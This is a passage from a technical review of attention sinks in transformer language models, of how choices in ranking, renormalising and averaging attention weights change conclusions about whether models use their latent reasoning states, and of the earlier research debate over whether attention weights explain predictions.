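Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters to see when the attention sink forms. It appeared after 1,000 to 2,000 of the 20,000 training steps and then grew stronger. With a low learning rate, it appeared later and stayed weaker. It disappeared when they cut the training data far enough.

Training also determines where the sink is. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first token of every training text with a random one, the sink rate rose from 18% to 27%, so the sink doesn't require a predictable first word. When they randomised the first two tokens, the sink moved to the second. When they placed the same token second or third in every text, the sink moved to that token.

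The length of the training texts also affects how often sinks form. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same total amount of text, split into pieces of different lengths. Models trained on 128-token pieces had almost no sinks, and the sink rate generally rose with length, although all the models predicted text about equally well.

### A way for a head to do nothing

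Many heads do a specialised job that is needed only occasionally. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. The apostrophe has the longest value vector in their example. The rest of the time, the head attends to the start token, which has the shortest value vector, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

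The best evidence that sinks serve this purpose comes from models whose heads have another way to add nothing to their output. Gu and colleagues gave every head an extra learned key with a value vector of zero. The sink moved entirely to the extra key, with a sink rate of 73.3% there and 0% at the first token, and the models predicted text as well as before. The researchers then lengthened the extra value vector so that attending to it would affect the head's output. At 20 times the base length, the sink rate fell to 1.5% at the extra key and rose to 25.9% at the first token.

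Replacing the softmax with a sigmoid removes the need for a sink, because a sigmoid scores each token separately and the weights needn't sum to 1. This change cut the sink rate from 18.2% to 0.4%, and rescaling the sigmoid weights to sum to 1 brought the sink back, at 30.2%. In models with a billion parameters, the sink rate was 2.5% with the sigmoid and 45.1% with the softmax, though the sigmoid version had a slightly higher loss (3.10 against 3.07). These results are strong evidence that the fixed sum causes most of the effect.

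Sun and colleagues interpret the same facts a little differently, arguing that the head adds a constant instead of nothing. They separated the sinks' contribution to a head's output in Llama 2 7B and found that it was nearly identical at every position and very similar across inputs. The difference between the two interpretations hardly changes how to read an attention list, because a constant carries no information about the question either.

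When Sun and colleagues set just four massive activations in Llama 2 7B to zero, perplexity on one test rose from 5.47 to infinity. When they instead set the same activations to their average over other texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47. The model needs these activations, but their small variations from one text to the next make no measurable difference. The damage from zeroing them is therefore not evidence that the sink holds crucial information about the text.

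### Protection against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues accept that sinks let heads do nothing, and they explain why this would benefit a whole network. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens. In a deep model with a long context, repeated mixing can make the tokens' vectors so similar that the differences between them are lost. Putting attention weight on a sink with a short value vector slows this mixing.

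Their mathematical argument bounds how strongly a small change to token $s$ can affect the final vector at token $t$. For a model with $L$ layers, the bound has the form

$$C^{L}\sum_{\text{routes } s\to t}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar a^{(\ell)}$$

Here $C$ is a constant that limits how much any layer can amplify a change. A route is the sequence of positions the information occupies after each layer, and $\bar a^{(\ell)}$ is the attention weight along the route's step in layer $\ell$, summed over heads, with an extra term when the information stays at the same position. If the sink takes 80% of the weight in every head, each step between ordinary tokens shrinks to a fifth, and a route with three such steps shrinks to less than a hundredth. The derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token would also change them.

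Experiments support this explanation. When Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model if they had removed the start token. The theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, which matches the Llama 3.1 rates and the results of the group's own training runs.

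Each of these results has another possible explanation. Removing the start token may have damaged Gemma in general, as it did the small models that always had one in training. Gu and colleagues compared several model families using the lower threshold and found that sinks grew with model size only in Pythia. Models with sigmoid attention do well without sinks, so a sink can't be the only defence against over-mixing, but this isn't a serious problem for the theory because a sigmoid head can limit mixing by giving every token a small weight.

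### Sinks at punctuation and other tokens

The first token is often not the only sink. Sun and colleagues sorted models by where massive activations occur, and attention concentrates on the same tokens:

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | GPT-2, MPT, Llama 2 13B |
| First token and the first full stop or line break | Llama 2 7B |
| First token, punctuation and some words such as "and", "from" and "of" | Llama 2 70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

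They suggest that a model can overwrite such tokens without losing much information, because the tokens mean little and the early layers may already have copied any meaning they had to other positions. This is a guess, and Kiya and colleagues leave open whether the lack of mixing can explain sinks in the middle of a text.

Leaving out the first token should remove the main sink from GPT-2's lists of top-attended tokens, but it may not be enough for other models. A ProsQA question consists of short sentences that each end in a full stop, so some of a model's attention to the question could be attention to full stops acting as sinks. The markers that open and close latent reasoning are also worth checking, because they are fixed tokens with no meaning of their own.

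### Tagging groups of tokens

The vector of a sink in the middle of a text may depend on the words before it, so the sink can serve a purpose that the first token cannot. *Attention Sinks* (2025) proposes a mechanism called "catch, tag, release" for these cases. Suppose a head has sinks at two tokens, and some later tokens attend mostly to one sink and some to the other (catch). Tokens that attend to the same sink receive nearly the same value vector, which works as a shared label (tag). The label stays in the residual stream, where later layers can use it to find the group again (release).

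The evidence includes one head in layer 3 with two clear sinks. The head's outputs fall into groups according to which sink each token attended to, and the same groups appear in the residual stream in deeper layers. Probes could also recover properties from the tags, such as whether a statement is true. According to *Attention Sinks*, the mechanism involves more heads in reasoning models.

Any head with two sinks would produce part of this result. If the sinks have different value vectors, the head's outputs must form groups, and the groups remain in the residual stream unless a later layer removes them. The probe results don't establish that the model uses the tags. Tagging is still a plausible exception to the rule that attention to a sink means nothing, because the choice between two sinks can carry information even if neither sink holds any of the relevant content.

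### Carrying a summary of the prompt

The causal mask in an ordinary language model prevents the first token from attending to later tokens, so this token can't gather information about the whole input, which is what some researchers have proposed sinks do. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (*BOS Summary*, 2026) confirmed that the start token's vector is nearly the same for every input in two vision-language models, which take both images and text. They cite other recent work suggesting that sinks in such models can carry global information and influence the output. That could be true of sinks among the image tokens, because those come later in the sequence.

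An older version of the idea comes from vision transformers, image models without a causal mask. Researchers had added extra tokens called registers to these models and suspected that the registers collected information about the whole image. Sun and colleagues replaced all register vectors in every layer with their averages over 10,000 images. The largest model's classification accuracy stayed at 87.0%, so the registers seem to act as constants, at least for this task.

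Zhu and colleagues also made the first token carry a summary by letting it attend to everything in a single layer while the model processed the prompt. They could then tell from the token's vector which of 500 inputs it came from, with up to 68% accuracy in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, where chance is 0.2%.

Later tokens then attended less to the first token, whose share of attention fell by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B but by only 2 points in Llama 3.1 8B. Llama nevertheless had the larger gain in accuracy, 3.6 points over the best competing method on four text benchmarks. The first token can therefore receive almost the same attention whether it is an empty sink or a useful source of information.

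### Designs that weaken or replace the sink

One way to free the first token is to provide a dedicated sink. Xiao and colleagues did this by adding a learned placeholder token at the start of every training text. Another way is to add a term to the softmax's denominator:

$$a_{i,j}=\frac{\exp(s_{i,j})}{\exp(z)+\sum_{m\le i}\exp(s_{i,m})}$$

The extra term takes up attention weight without copying anything. Fixing $z$ at 0 gives softmax-off-by-one. Xiao and colleagues found that a small model trained with this variant still relied on its first few tokens. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models instead learn a separate $z$ for each head.

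A learned sink term doesn't always replace the first token. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, tried one in a pilot model with 10 billion parameters. It absorbed most of the surplus attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. Gu and colleagues got a stronger result with their extra key. The extra key may work better because its score varies with the query, whereas $z$ is the same for every query. Model size or training could also explain the difference.

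The learned term did not consistently improve prediction, so Lai and colleagues left it out of the final design, which MiniMax uses in its open model M3. In this design, each position attends only to a few selected blocks of earlier tokens. The researchers initially forced the model to include the first block, but when they dropped this rule, the model learned to select that block anyway. Every head they sampled gave a substantial share of its attention to the first token.

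Gated attention changes the head's output instead of its weights. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that an input-dependent gate lets a head output nothing, which removes the need for a sink. Kiya and colleagues cite gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next as recent designs that reflect a growing effort to reduce sinks. According to *Attention Sinks*, another common change, normalising queries and keys, leaves sinks just as frequent.

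Replacing softmax attention entirely may not remove the sink either. Mamba models have no attention heads and instead pass information along in a running state, but researchers can rewrite their computation as if they had attention weights. Ran-Milo and colleagues cite a 2025 study of Mamba as reporting little or no sink. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) found one that grew with depth and dominated the last layers. The results may differ because the studies measured the sink differently.

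Removing the sink also changes how to interpret the remaining attention weights. With a learned sink term, the weights on real tokens sum to less than 1, so a given weight is a larger share of what the head copies. In a gated model, a head could put 90% of its weight on a latent state and still contribute nothing if its gate is closed. GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, the base models in most of the latent-reasoning tests so far, have neither a learned sink term nor gating.

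## How do ranking and averaging choices change the result?

Researchers rarely report raw attention weights. They leave some tokens out, pick layers and heads, and average or rank what remains. Depending on these choices, the same weights can be evidence that a model attends to its latent states or that it doesn't.

### One set of weights, two headlines

A hypothetical attention head can attend to 100 positions when the model predicts its answer. It gives 0.64 of its attention to the first token (a sink), 0.02 to each of six latent states, and 0.021 to each of ten question tokens. The other 83 positions share the remaining 0.03.

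| Group | Positions | Mass | Lift | Mass without sink | Lift without sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 1 | 64% | 64 | – | – |
| Latent states | 6 | 12% | 2.0 | 33% | 5.5 |
| Ten question tokens | 10 | 21% | 2.1 | 58% | 5.8 |
| All others | 83 | 3% | 0.04 | 8% | 0.1 |

The same attention weights can support opposite conclusions about whether the model uses its latent states. If a researcher lists the ten most-attended tokens and leaves out the sink, the list contains only question tokens, and the researcher could conclude that the model bypasses its latent states. But those states receive 12% of the attention mass while making up 6% of the positions, a lift of 2.0. If the researcher removes the sink and rescales the other weights to sum to 1, the latent states' share rises to 33%, a lift of about 5.5. The researcher could then report that the answer attends to the latent states more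 than five times as much as it would under uniform attention.

Both headline claims are arithmetically correct. The list excludes a latent state that misses the cutoff by 0.001 just as it excludes one that received no attention. A list of sixteen tokens would have included all six latent states.

A comparison of lifts depends on how the tokens are grouped. The ten question tokens have a slightly higher lift than the latent states, but they are a group only because they got the most attention. Suppose the whole question has 70 tokens, and the other 60 are among the 83 that get almost no attention. The whole question then has a mass of 23% and a lift of only 0.33, so the average latent state gets about six times as much attention as the average question token.

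### Which tokens to drop as sinks

Cui and colleagues left only the top token off their lists. This works if there is exactly one sink. A second sink would take a place on the list and lower the lift of every real token. If there is no sink, the rule removes the token the answer attends to most, which could be a latent state.

Some reasoning models commonly have several sinks. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning from its R1 model. The first three tokens were sinks from an early layer onward. Some other tokens, including those at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 of one text, behaved normally up to layer 22 and then became sinks. These secondary sinks attract significant attention, though less than the first token.

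The number of secondary sinks varies widely between models. On the same 30 reasoning traces, Wong and colleagues counted 75 in this model, 33,727 in Qwen3-32B and none in Llama 3.1 8B. They identified these sinks by how closely a token's hidden vector matched the direction of the first token's.

About 18% of the secondary sinks in the DeepSeek model were the digit 1. On a top-k list, a "1" from the middle of a calculation looks like an intermediate result that the model retrieves when it answers, so failing to identify a secondary sink can make the model seem to use its reasoning more than it does.

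Dropping the first token by position can also fail. When Gu and colleagues trained small models with the first five tokens as a prefix the models didn't have to predict, the sink could be any of those five.

Other models have almost no sink to drop. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), adding a gate to each head's output cut the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. But a model's design doesn't reliably predict the size of its sink. In the much smaller models of *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, a gate only reduced the share from 31.6% to 26.1%. gpt-oss has a learned sink term, but *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes the model's attention to the first token as rising and falling from layer to layer, perhaps because some layers attend only to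 nearby tokens. It is safest to measure the sink in each layer before choosing a rule.

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), which uses attention to weight the tokens of a response during training, resets the weights of the first $K$ tokens of any sufficiently long response to the average and rescales the rest. With $K=1$, the latent states in the example again have a lift of 5.5. The rule is fully specified and easy to reproduce, but it treats the first $K$ tokens as sinks even when they aren't.

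### Whether to renormalise

Within one head, renormalising multiplies every remaining weight by the same number. This preserves their order and the ratio between any two groups, but it can lift a group from below the uniform level to above it.

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show what the rescaling leaves out. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, a head's output before the output matrix is approximately

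$$(1-a_{\text{sink}})\sum_{j\ne \text{sink}}\tilde a_j v_j,\qquad \tilde a_j=\frac{a_j}{1-a_{\text{sink}}}$$

The renormalised weights $\tilde a_j$ describe the mixture that the head copies, and the factor in front scales that mixture. In the example, the latent states make up 33% of the mixture, but the factor is only 0.36. Fu and colleagues also set the first token's value vector to zero and found that performance barely dropped, which supports treating the sink as empty.

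Removing the sink and renormalising the remaining attention distorts the result most when a researcher then averages over heads. Suppose head A puts 0.95 on the sink and 0.05 on the latent states, while head B puts 0.20 on the sink, 0.08 on the latent states and 0.72 on the question. Renormalising each head first gives the latent states 100% in A and 10% in B, an average of 55%. Averaging first and then renormalising gives 15%. The first method counts a nearly inactive head as much as an active one, which inflates the share of whatever non-sink tokens the inactive heads attend to. This could matter in practice, because Fu and colleagues cite work in which removing over a quarter of a model's heads preserved its accuracy.

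Learned sink terms can also distort comparisons between models. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that gpt-oss discards the sink's share of attention without renormalising the remaining weights. Comparing these raw weights with renormalised weights from another model would make gpt-oss seem to attend less to everything.

### One layer or all of them

The size of the sink depends heavily on the layer. In the ungated model that Qiu and colleagues tested, the first token received 46.7% of attention on average but 83% in layer 21. If the remaining attention were spread evenly over the other tokens, a group of latent states would have a lift of about 0.53 at the average sink size and 0.17 in layer 21, solely because the sink is larger there. Raw lift from a layer with a strong sink therefore makes reasoning states seem to get little attention, even if they get as much as every other token after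 the first.

Layers also differ in how they attend to tokens other than the sink. *FROST* (2026) includes an attention map of Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning answering one GSM8K question. Attention is fairly uniform in the shallow layers and concentrates on the reasoning steps and final answer in deeper ones. *From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines three distilled DeepSeek R1 models, in which the heads that attend most from the answer to the written reasoning are mainly in the middle layers. Suleymanzade and colleagues used only the last layer to compare MUX with CODI, which could miss such heads and suggest that a model bypasses its reasoning. Averaging over all layers includes these heads but dilutes their effect on the result.

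Late layers are also harder to interpret because earlier layers have already mixed information from different tokens. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) traced how much each input word contributed to what the attention heads gathered in BERT, an older language model without a causal mask. The contributions were much more uniform than the attention maps suggested, especially after layer 4.

A causal mask limits how this mixing can mislead. The question's tokens come before the latent states, so they can't contain anything computed there. The words "The answer is" come after the latent states and can contain information from them, as with CODI, so attention mass counted only at the latent positions may understate how much the model uses that information.

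### Averaging over heads

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes the choice of how to combine heads as critical, because different heads often concentrate on different parts of a text. Suppose one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads puts 0.90 of its attention on the latent states and each of the others puts 0.01. The average across heads is 0.016. If the states occupy 6% of the context, their lift is 0.016 / 0.06, or 0.27, so it looks as if the model bypasses them even though one head attends mostly to them.

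In a real example from Zhang and colleagues, a distilled R1 model simplifying an algebraic expression wrongly wrote "C is 0" in its reasoning, which lost the constant term from its answer. Averaged over all heads, attention before this statement fell mostly on nearby words, but one head in layer 16 gave about five times the average weight to an earlier remark that $0r^3$ "is just 0, so we can ignore that". The model had apparently confused the coefficient of $r^3$ with the constant. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from a single case, and the researchers didn't block that head to see whether the mistake went away.

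*An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) considers averaging, multiplying and selecting a single head or layer as ways to combine attention across heads and layers. Multiplying gives a low score to a token if even one head gives it little weight. Taking the maximum or picking the most striking head has the opposite bias to averaging. It can overstate attention to the latent states, because one of 144 heads may well give them a large weight by chance.

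Choosing heads on one set of problems and measuring them on another guards against this. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) ran a related check in *Thought Anchors* on heads that focus on a few sentences of written reasoning. They split their problems into two halves and scored how concentrated each head's attention was in each half. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.67, so the tendency is fairly stable, but this doesn't show that the heads affect the answer.

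### How large each group is

Adding up attention over groups of tokens favours large groups. Zhang and colleagues total the attention from the answer to each segment of the text and find that written reasoning gets a substantial share. They warn that some early heads spread their attention almost evenly over tokens such as punctuation and prepositions, so a long segment gets more of it just because it is long. They think heads in the middle layers are less affected.

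Lift corrects for length but can hide a heavily attended token in a long group. Suppose the context contains 1,000 tokens of reasoning and 100 of question, and a head puts 0.4 of its attention on one number in the reasoning and spreads the other 0.6 evenly over the question. The reasoning has a lift of 0.44 and the question 6.6, even though the number receives far more attention than any other token.

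Lift also has a maximum, which is the number of positions in the context divided by the number in the group. The maximum is 1.1 for the reasoning here, but 11 for six latent states among 66 tokens. Comparing the lift of written reasoning with that of latent states is therefore misleading unless the two groups take up similar shares of the context.

### How close each group is to the answer

Many heads attend mainly to nearby tokens. Because the reasoning comes between the question and the answer, these heads tend to attend to it more than to the question, whatever the reasoning contains. Zhang and colleagues suggest that distance is one reason answers in their models attended relatively little to the question. One control would be a model like the one Aswal and colleagues used, with fixed learned tokens in place of the latent states. Researchers could then measure how much attention those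 positions get without any fed-back reasoning.

Bogdan and colleagues controlled for distance by counting only pairs of sentences at least four apart. They also averaged over token pairs so that longer sentences would not score higher. But ignoring nearby pairs can hide real dependence, because the next line often uses the result of a calculation. There is a hint of this in their causal tests, which measured how one sentence affects another both by blocking attention to the earlier sentence and by regenerating the reasoning from that point. The two measures correlated at 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The distance rule may partly explain why calculation steps received so little attention in their analysis.

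### Which answer token to examine

When an answer takes several tokens, the later ones can depend on the earlier ones. Once Coconut has produced "ger", it can complete "gerpus" by copying from the question. Averaging over all three tokens would therefore make the latent states look less important than they were when the model chose the name.

The choice of positions also affects comparisons between models. For example, MUX's lead over CODI in lift was 84% at the colon but 17% over all five positions leading up to the answer.

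The R1 models often write out a solution again after reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues found heads whose attention moved along the reasoning as the model wrote its answer. Averaging over a long answer therefore includes much attention that may help restate the steps rather than determine the result.

*Think Clearly* (2025) instead measures attention from the marker that ends the reasoning, to find steps the model can do without. However, in the three models that Zhang and colleagues tested, answers hardly attended to this marker, so the marker may attend to different parts of the reasoning than the answer uses.

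### What a report must state

Another team should be able to recompute an attention figure from the same model. For that, a report has to give:

- **Model and data:** the model version, the prompts, the number of problems and the software that computed attention. Hugging Face's *gpt oss* documentation, for example, warns that one common attention routine doesn't support the model's learned sinks.
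- **Answer position:** the exact position that supplies the weights, because an error of one token can mean measuring attention after the answer is already known.
- **Layers and heads:** which ones the figure includes, how the researchers chose them and how they combined them. Suleymanzade and colleagues specify the last layer but not how they combined its heads.
- **Sinks:** how the researchers identified them, which tokens they removed and how much attention those tokens had.
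- **Order of steps:** whether renormalising came before or after averaging over heads, layers and answer positions.
- **Groups:** which tokens belong to each, how many there are, and where the markers around the reasoning count.
- **Result:** the weights behind any top-k list, the value of $k$, and how much mass and lift vary between problems.

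## What did the debate over attention as explanation show?

A fully documented attention figure can still be a poor guide to what a model used. Researchers began debating this in 2019, mostly for small text classifiers, and both sides turned out to be partly right.

The typical classifier has a much simpler structure than GPT-2. A bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text once in each direction, produces a hidden vector $h_t$ for each word. One attention head then gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$, and the model predicts from the weighted sum. For a task with two classes, the predicted probability is

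$$\hat y=\sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta\cdot h_t)\Big)$$

where $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. There is one weight per word, so nobody has to choose layers or average heads.

### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both ideas on sentiment, news and medical classification, question answering, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

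For the first test, they used two other measures. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input, and leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Each range below covers a task's two classes.

| Task | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and gradient, each word processed alone | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM |
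|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Questions needing two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

Kendall's τ weights the order of unimportant words as heavily as the order of important ones. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) argues that this often makes the resulting correlations misleading. Jain and Wallace had anticipated this objection. Noise from unimportant words should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, but those two agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either. Still, *Order in the Court* (2021) reports that explanation methods in general tend to disagree, so a low correlation with one of them is weak evidence against attention.

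In the second test, Jain and Wallace searched for attention weights that were as different as possible from the model's own but changed the prediction for each text by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They often found weights that were nearly as different as possible. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 both times. Shuffling the weights at random changed this probability by a median of only 0.006.

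The formula above shows how this can happen. The prediction depends only on the weighted average of the word scores $\theta\cdot h_t$, and an average of about −4.6 gives a probability of 0.01. If the LSTM has spread the review's negativity so widely that "waste" and "was" both score −4.6, putting all the weight on either word gives the same probability. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* supports this account with its finding that training an LSTM to keep its hidden vectors distinct raised the correlation between attention and gradients by 65% in relative terms.

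The diabetes task was a partial exception. A few words in a hospital record are strong signs of diabetes, and when the model had predicted the disease, moving attention elsewhere usually changed the prediction.

### Removing the most attended items

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) applied a less demanding standard. They ignored what happened before the attention layer and tested only whether the attention weights rank the layer's input vectors by importance. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their classifiers had five or ten classes. The main design attended first to words and then to sentences, and the tests removed sentences.

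In 8–12% of cases, removing the most attended sentence changed the decision and removing a random sentence did not. The reverse happened in under 3%. The top weight therefore gives some information about which sentence matters, but in 84–90% of cases neither removal changed the decision. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often spread over a document. If several sentences in a question are about sport, any one of them is enough to classify the question.

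This makes removal tests harder to interpret, because a sentence can influence the prediction even if a duplicate makes it unnecessary. The first four latent states in Liang and Pan's small CODI model are redundant in the same way.

To deal with redundancy, Serrano and Smith removed items in ranked order, from the top, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by the gradient with respect to each attention weight. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Many decisions changed only after most of the items had been removed.

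The gap depended on how far the encoder mixed information between words. Decisions changed much sooner when each word's vector drew only on close neighbours, and sooner still with no mixing. Without mixing, attention ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, which seems a fair summary of their results.

### Could a trained model have produced those weights?

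Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the model that computes them. The search picked new weights separately for each text, without requiring that any trained model could produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation need not be the only one possible.

They proposed four checks:

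1. Replace the attention weights with uniform ones. If the model does just as well, its attention is a poor test case.
2. Retrain with different random seeds to see how much attention varies anyway.
3. Give the weights to a simpler model that processes each word alone, and see whether they help it.
4. Train a whole second model to match the first one's predictions while attending as differently as possible.

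The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The last three columns are for the simpler model in the third check.

| Task | LSTM, own weights | LSTM, uniform | Simple model, uniform | Simple model, LSTM's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
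| Short reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On two news tasks, replacing the learned attention weights with uniform ones lowered the score by less than 0.01, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those tasks from the debate. For hospital records of patients without diabetes, attention varied a lot between ordinary training runs with different random seeds, which makes the alternative attention weights found by Jain and Wallace less surprising.

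The fourth check partly supported Jain and Wallace. On film reviews, an adversary had an F1 of 0.906, and its predictions differed from the original model's by only 0.014 on average. Its attention differed by 0.405, out of a maximum of 0.69. Trained models can therefore make similar predictions with quite different attention. But for the same change in predictions, the trained adversaries' attention differed from the original much less than the attention found by the text-by-text search.

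Neither the third nor the fourth check shows what the original model used. Weights that help a simpler model must favor words that are informative about the label, but the LSTM may depend on other words. An adversary trained to attend to different words may also rely on them, in which case both sets of weights could be accurate.

Later work found that whether attention explains a prediction depends heavily on the task. According to *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019), shuffling the attention weights usually left predictions unchanged when the input was a single text, but not when the model had to relate two texts. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that adversarial training failed to produce different attention weights on question answering and inference. Answering a ProsQA question is closer to these tasks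 than to a single-text task such as classifying film reviews.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Part of the disagreement was about the word "explanation". In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction. Jain and Wallace were testing faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that an explanation can be plausible even if alternative explanations exist, though they accepted that the alternatives should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation.

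An explanation can be convincing to people without being faithful to how the model made its prediction. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) describes models trained to move attention away from chosen words, and people found the resulting attention maps believable. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, note that these models demonstrably still relied on those words. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who trusts a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

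In the list for CODI, a latent state attends to "1" and "7" and decodes to "7", which looks like a very plausible example of multiplication. It seems plausible because readers know arithmetic, so its plausibility isn't evidence of faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg also identify the assumptions behind each test. The trained adversary is evidence against attention as explanation only if two models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way, which is doubtful. They think no explanation method will be strictly faithful, because every explanation simplifies. A determined researcher can therefore always find a counterexample, in their view. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

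### The case for gradients and other input measures

Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone would use attention for this purpose. If a developer wants to know which input words mattered most, several methods measure that directly. One is gradient times input, which scores input $x_i$ as

$$\nabla_{x_i} f(x)\cdot x_i$$

where $f$ is the model's output for the chosen class. Multiplying by the input matters. Suppose the output is $3x_1+0.5x_2$, with $x_1=0.1$ and $x_2=4$. The output is more sensitive to $x_1$, whose gradient is 3, but $x_2$ contributes 2 to it and $x_1$ only 0.3.

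Such methods follow the computation from input to output, while an attention weight measures one point in it, where the vectors may already contain information from other words. They also take little compute, usually one extra backward pass. A latent state enters the model as an input vector, so researchers could compute the same score for it.

The alternatives also have problems. Deleting a word can change the prediction simply because the resulting text is unlike anything in training. Some gradient methods are unreliable, and a list of scores shows little about how inputs combine. Bastings and Filippova still think the role of attention inside a model is worth studying.

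### What carries over to language models

The finding about mixing applies best to transformers, because attention became a worse guide once the vectors contained context, and a transformer adds context in every layer. But the causal mask prevents one problem of the bidirectional LSTM, which can pass the meaning of "waste" back to an earlier "was".

The finding that attention hardly matters does not carry over to transformer language models. In the classifiers, the LSTM had already passed information between words before the attention layer, so uniform attention weights did little harm. In a transformer, only attention moves information between positions within a forward pass. The rates at which decisions changed don't carry over either. Serrano and Smith warn that almost anything might change the top prediction in language modelling, because there are so many possible outputs, and that models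 with several heads or layers of attention may behave differently.

Two of Wiegreffe and Pinter's checks apply almost unchanged to latent reasoning. The first is whether the task requires the mechanism. Coconut solves ProsQA equally well without latent states, so its attention to them would explain little on that task. The second compares training runs that use different random seeds. The difference in lift between MUX and CODI means more if it exceeds the variation between runs of the same method.

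In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head. Average attention to these tokens rose by 16–24% at short range, but GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B used their context no better. This shows that giving tokens more attention need not make them more useful, although the Llama tests had only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya also conclude that such tokens contribute through their hidden states and not through the attention they receive. That goes too far, because later positions can only read those hidden states by attending to them.

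*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) compares weights with causal effects in a transformer whose layers also attend to the outputs of earlier layers. In the feed-forward blocks, the current layer's input received 60% of the weight, and removing it lowered the log-probability of the answer by 1.25. The original token embedding received less than half as much weight, but removing it lowered the log-probability by 6.38. This is the same kind of mismatch between weight and effect, but it is only an analogy for attention over tokens, because these weights are spread over layers.

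### Learning which heads to trust

The best evidence in favour of attention comes from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), which aimed to predict which earlier tokens would change a model's response if removed. The usual shortcut is to average attention over all layers and heads, as *ContextCite* (2024) did for one of its baselines. The average worked well for some models and badly for others. *ContextCite* also tried attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to account for how tokens mix information from one layer to the next, but the plain average did better.

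Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead learned how far to trust each head. They scored a piece of text $s$ as

$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention mass that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to $s$, averaged over the tokens of the response. To learn the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$, they blocked attention to random halves of the source tokens and recorded how the probability of the response changed. They did this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples.

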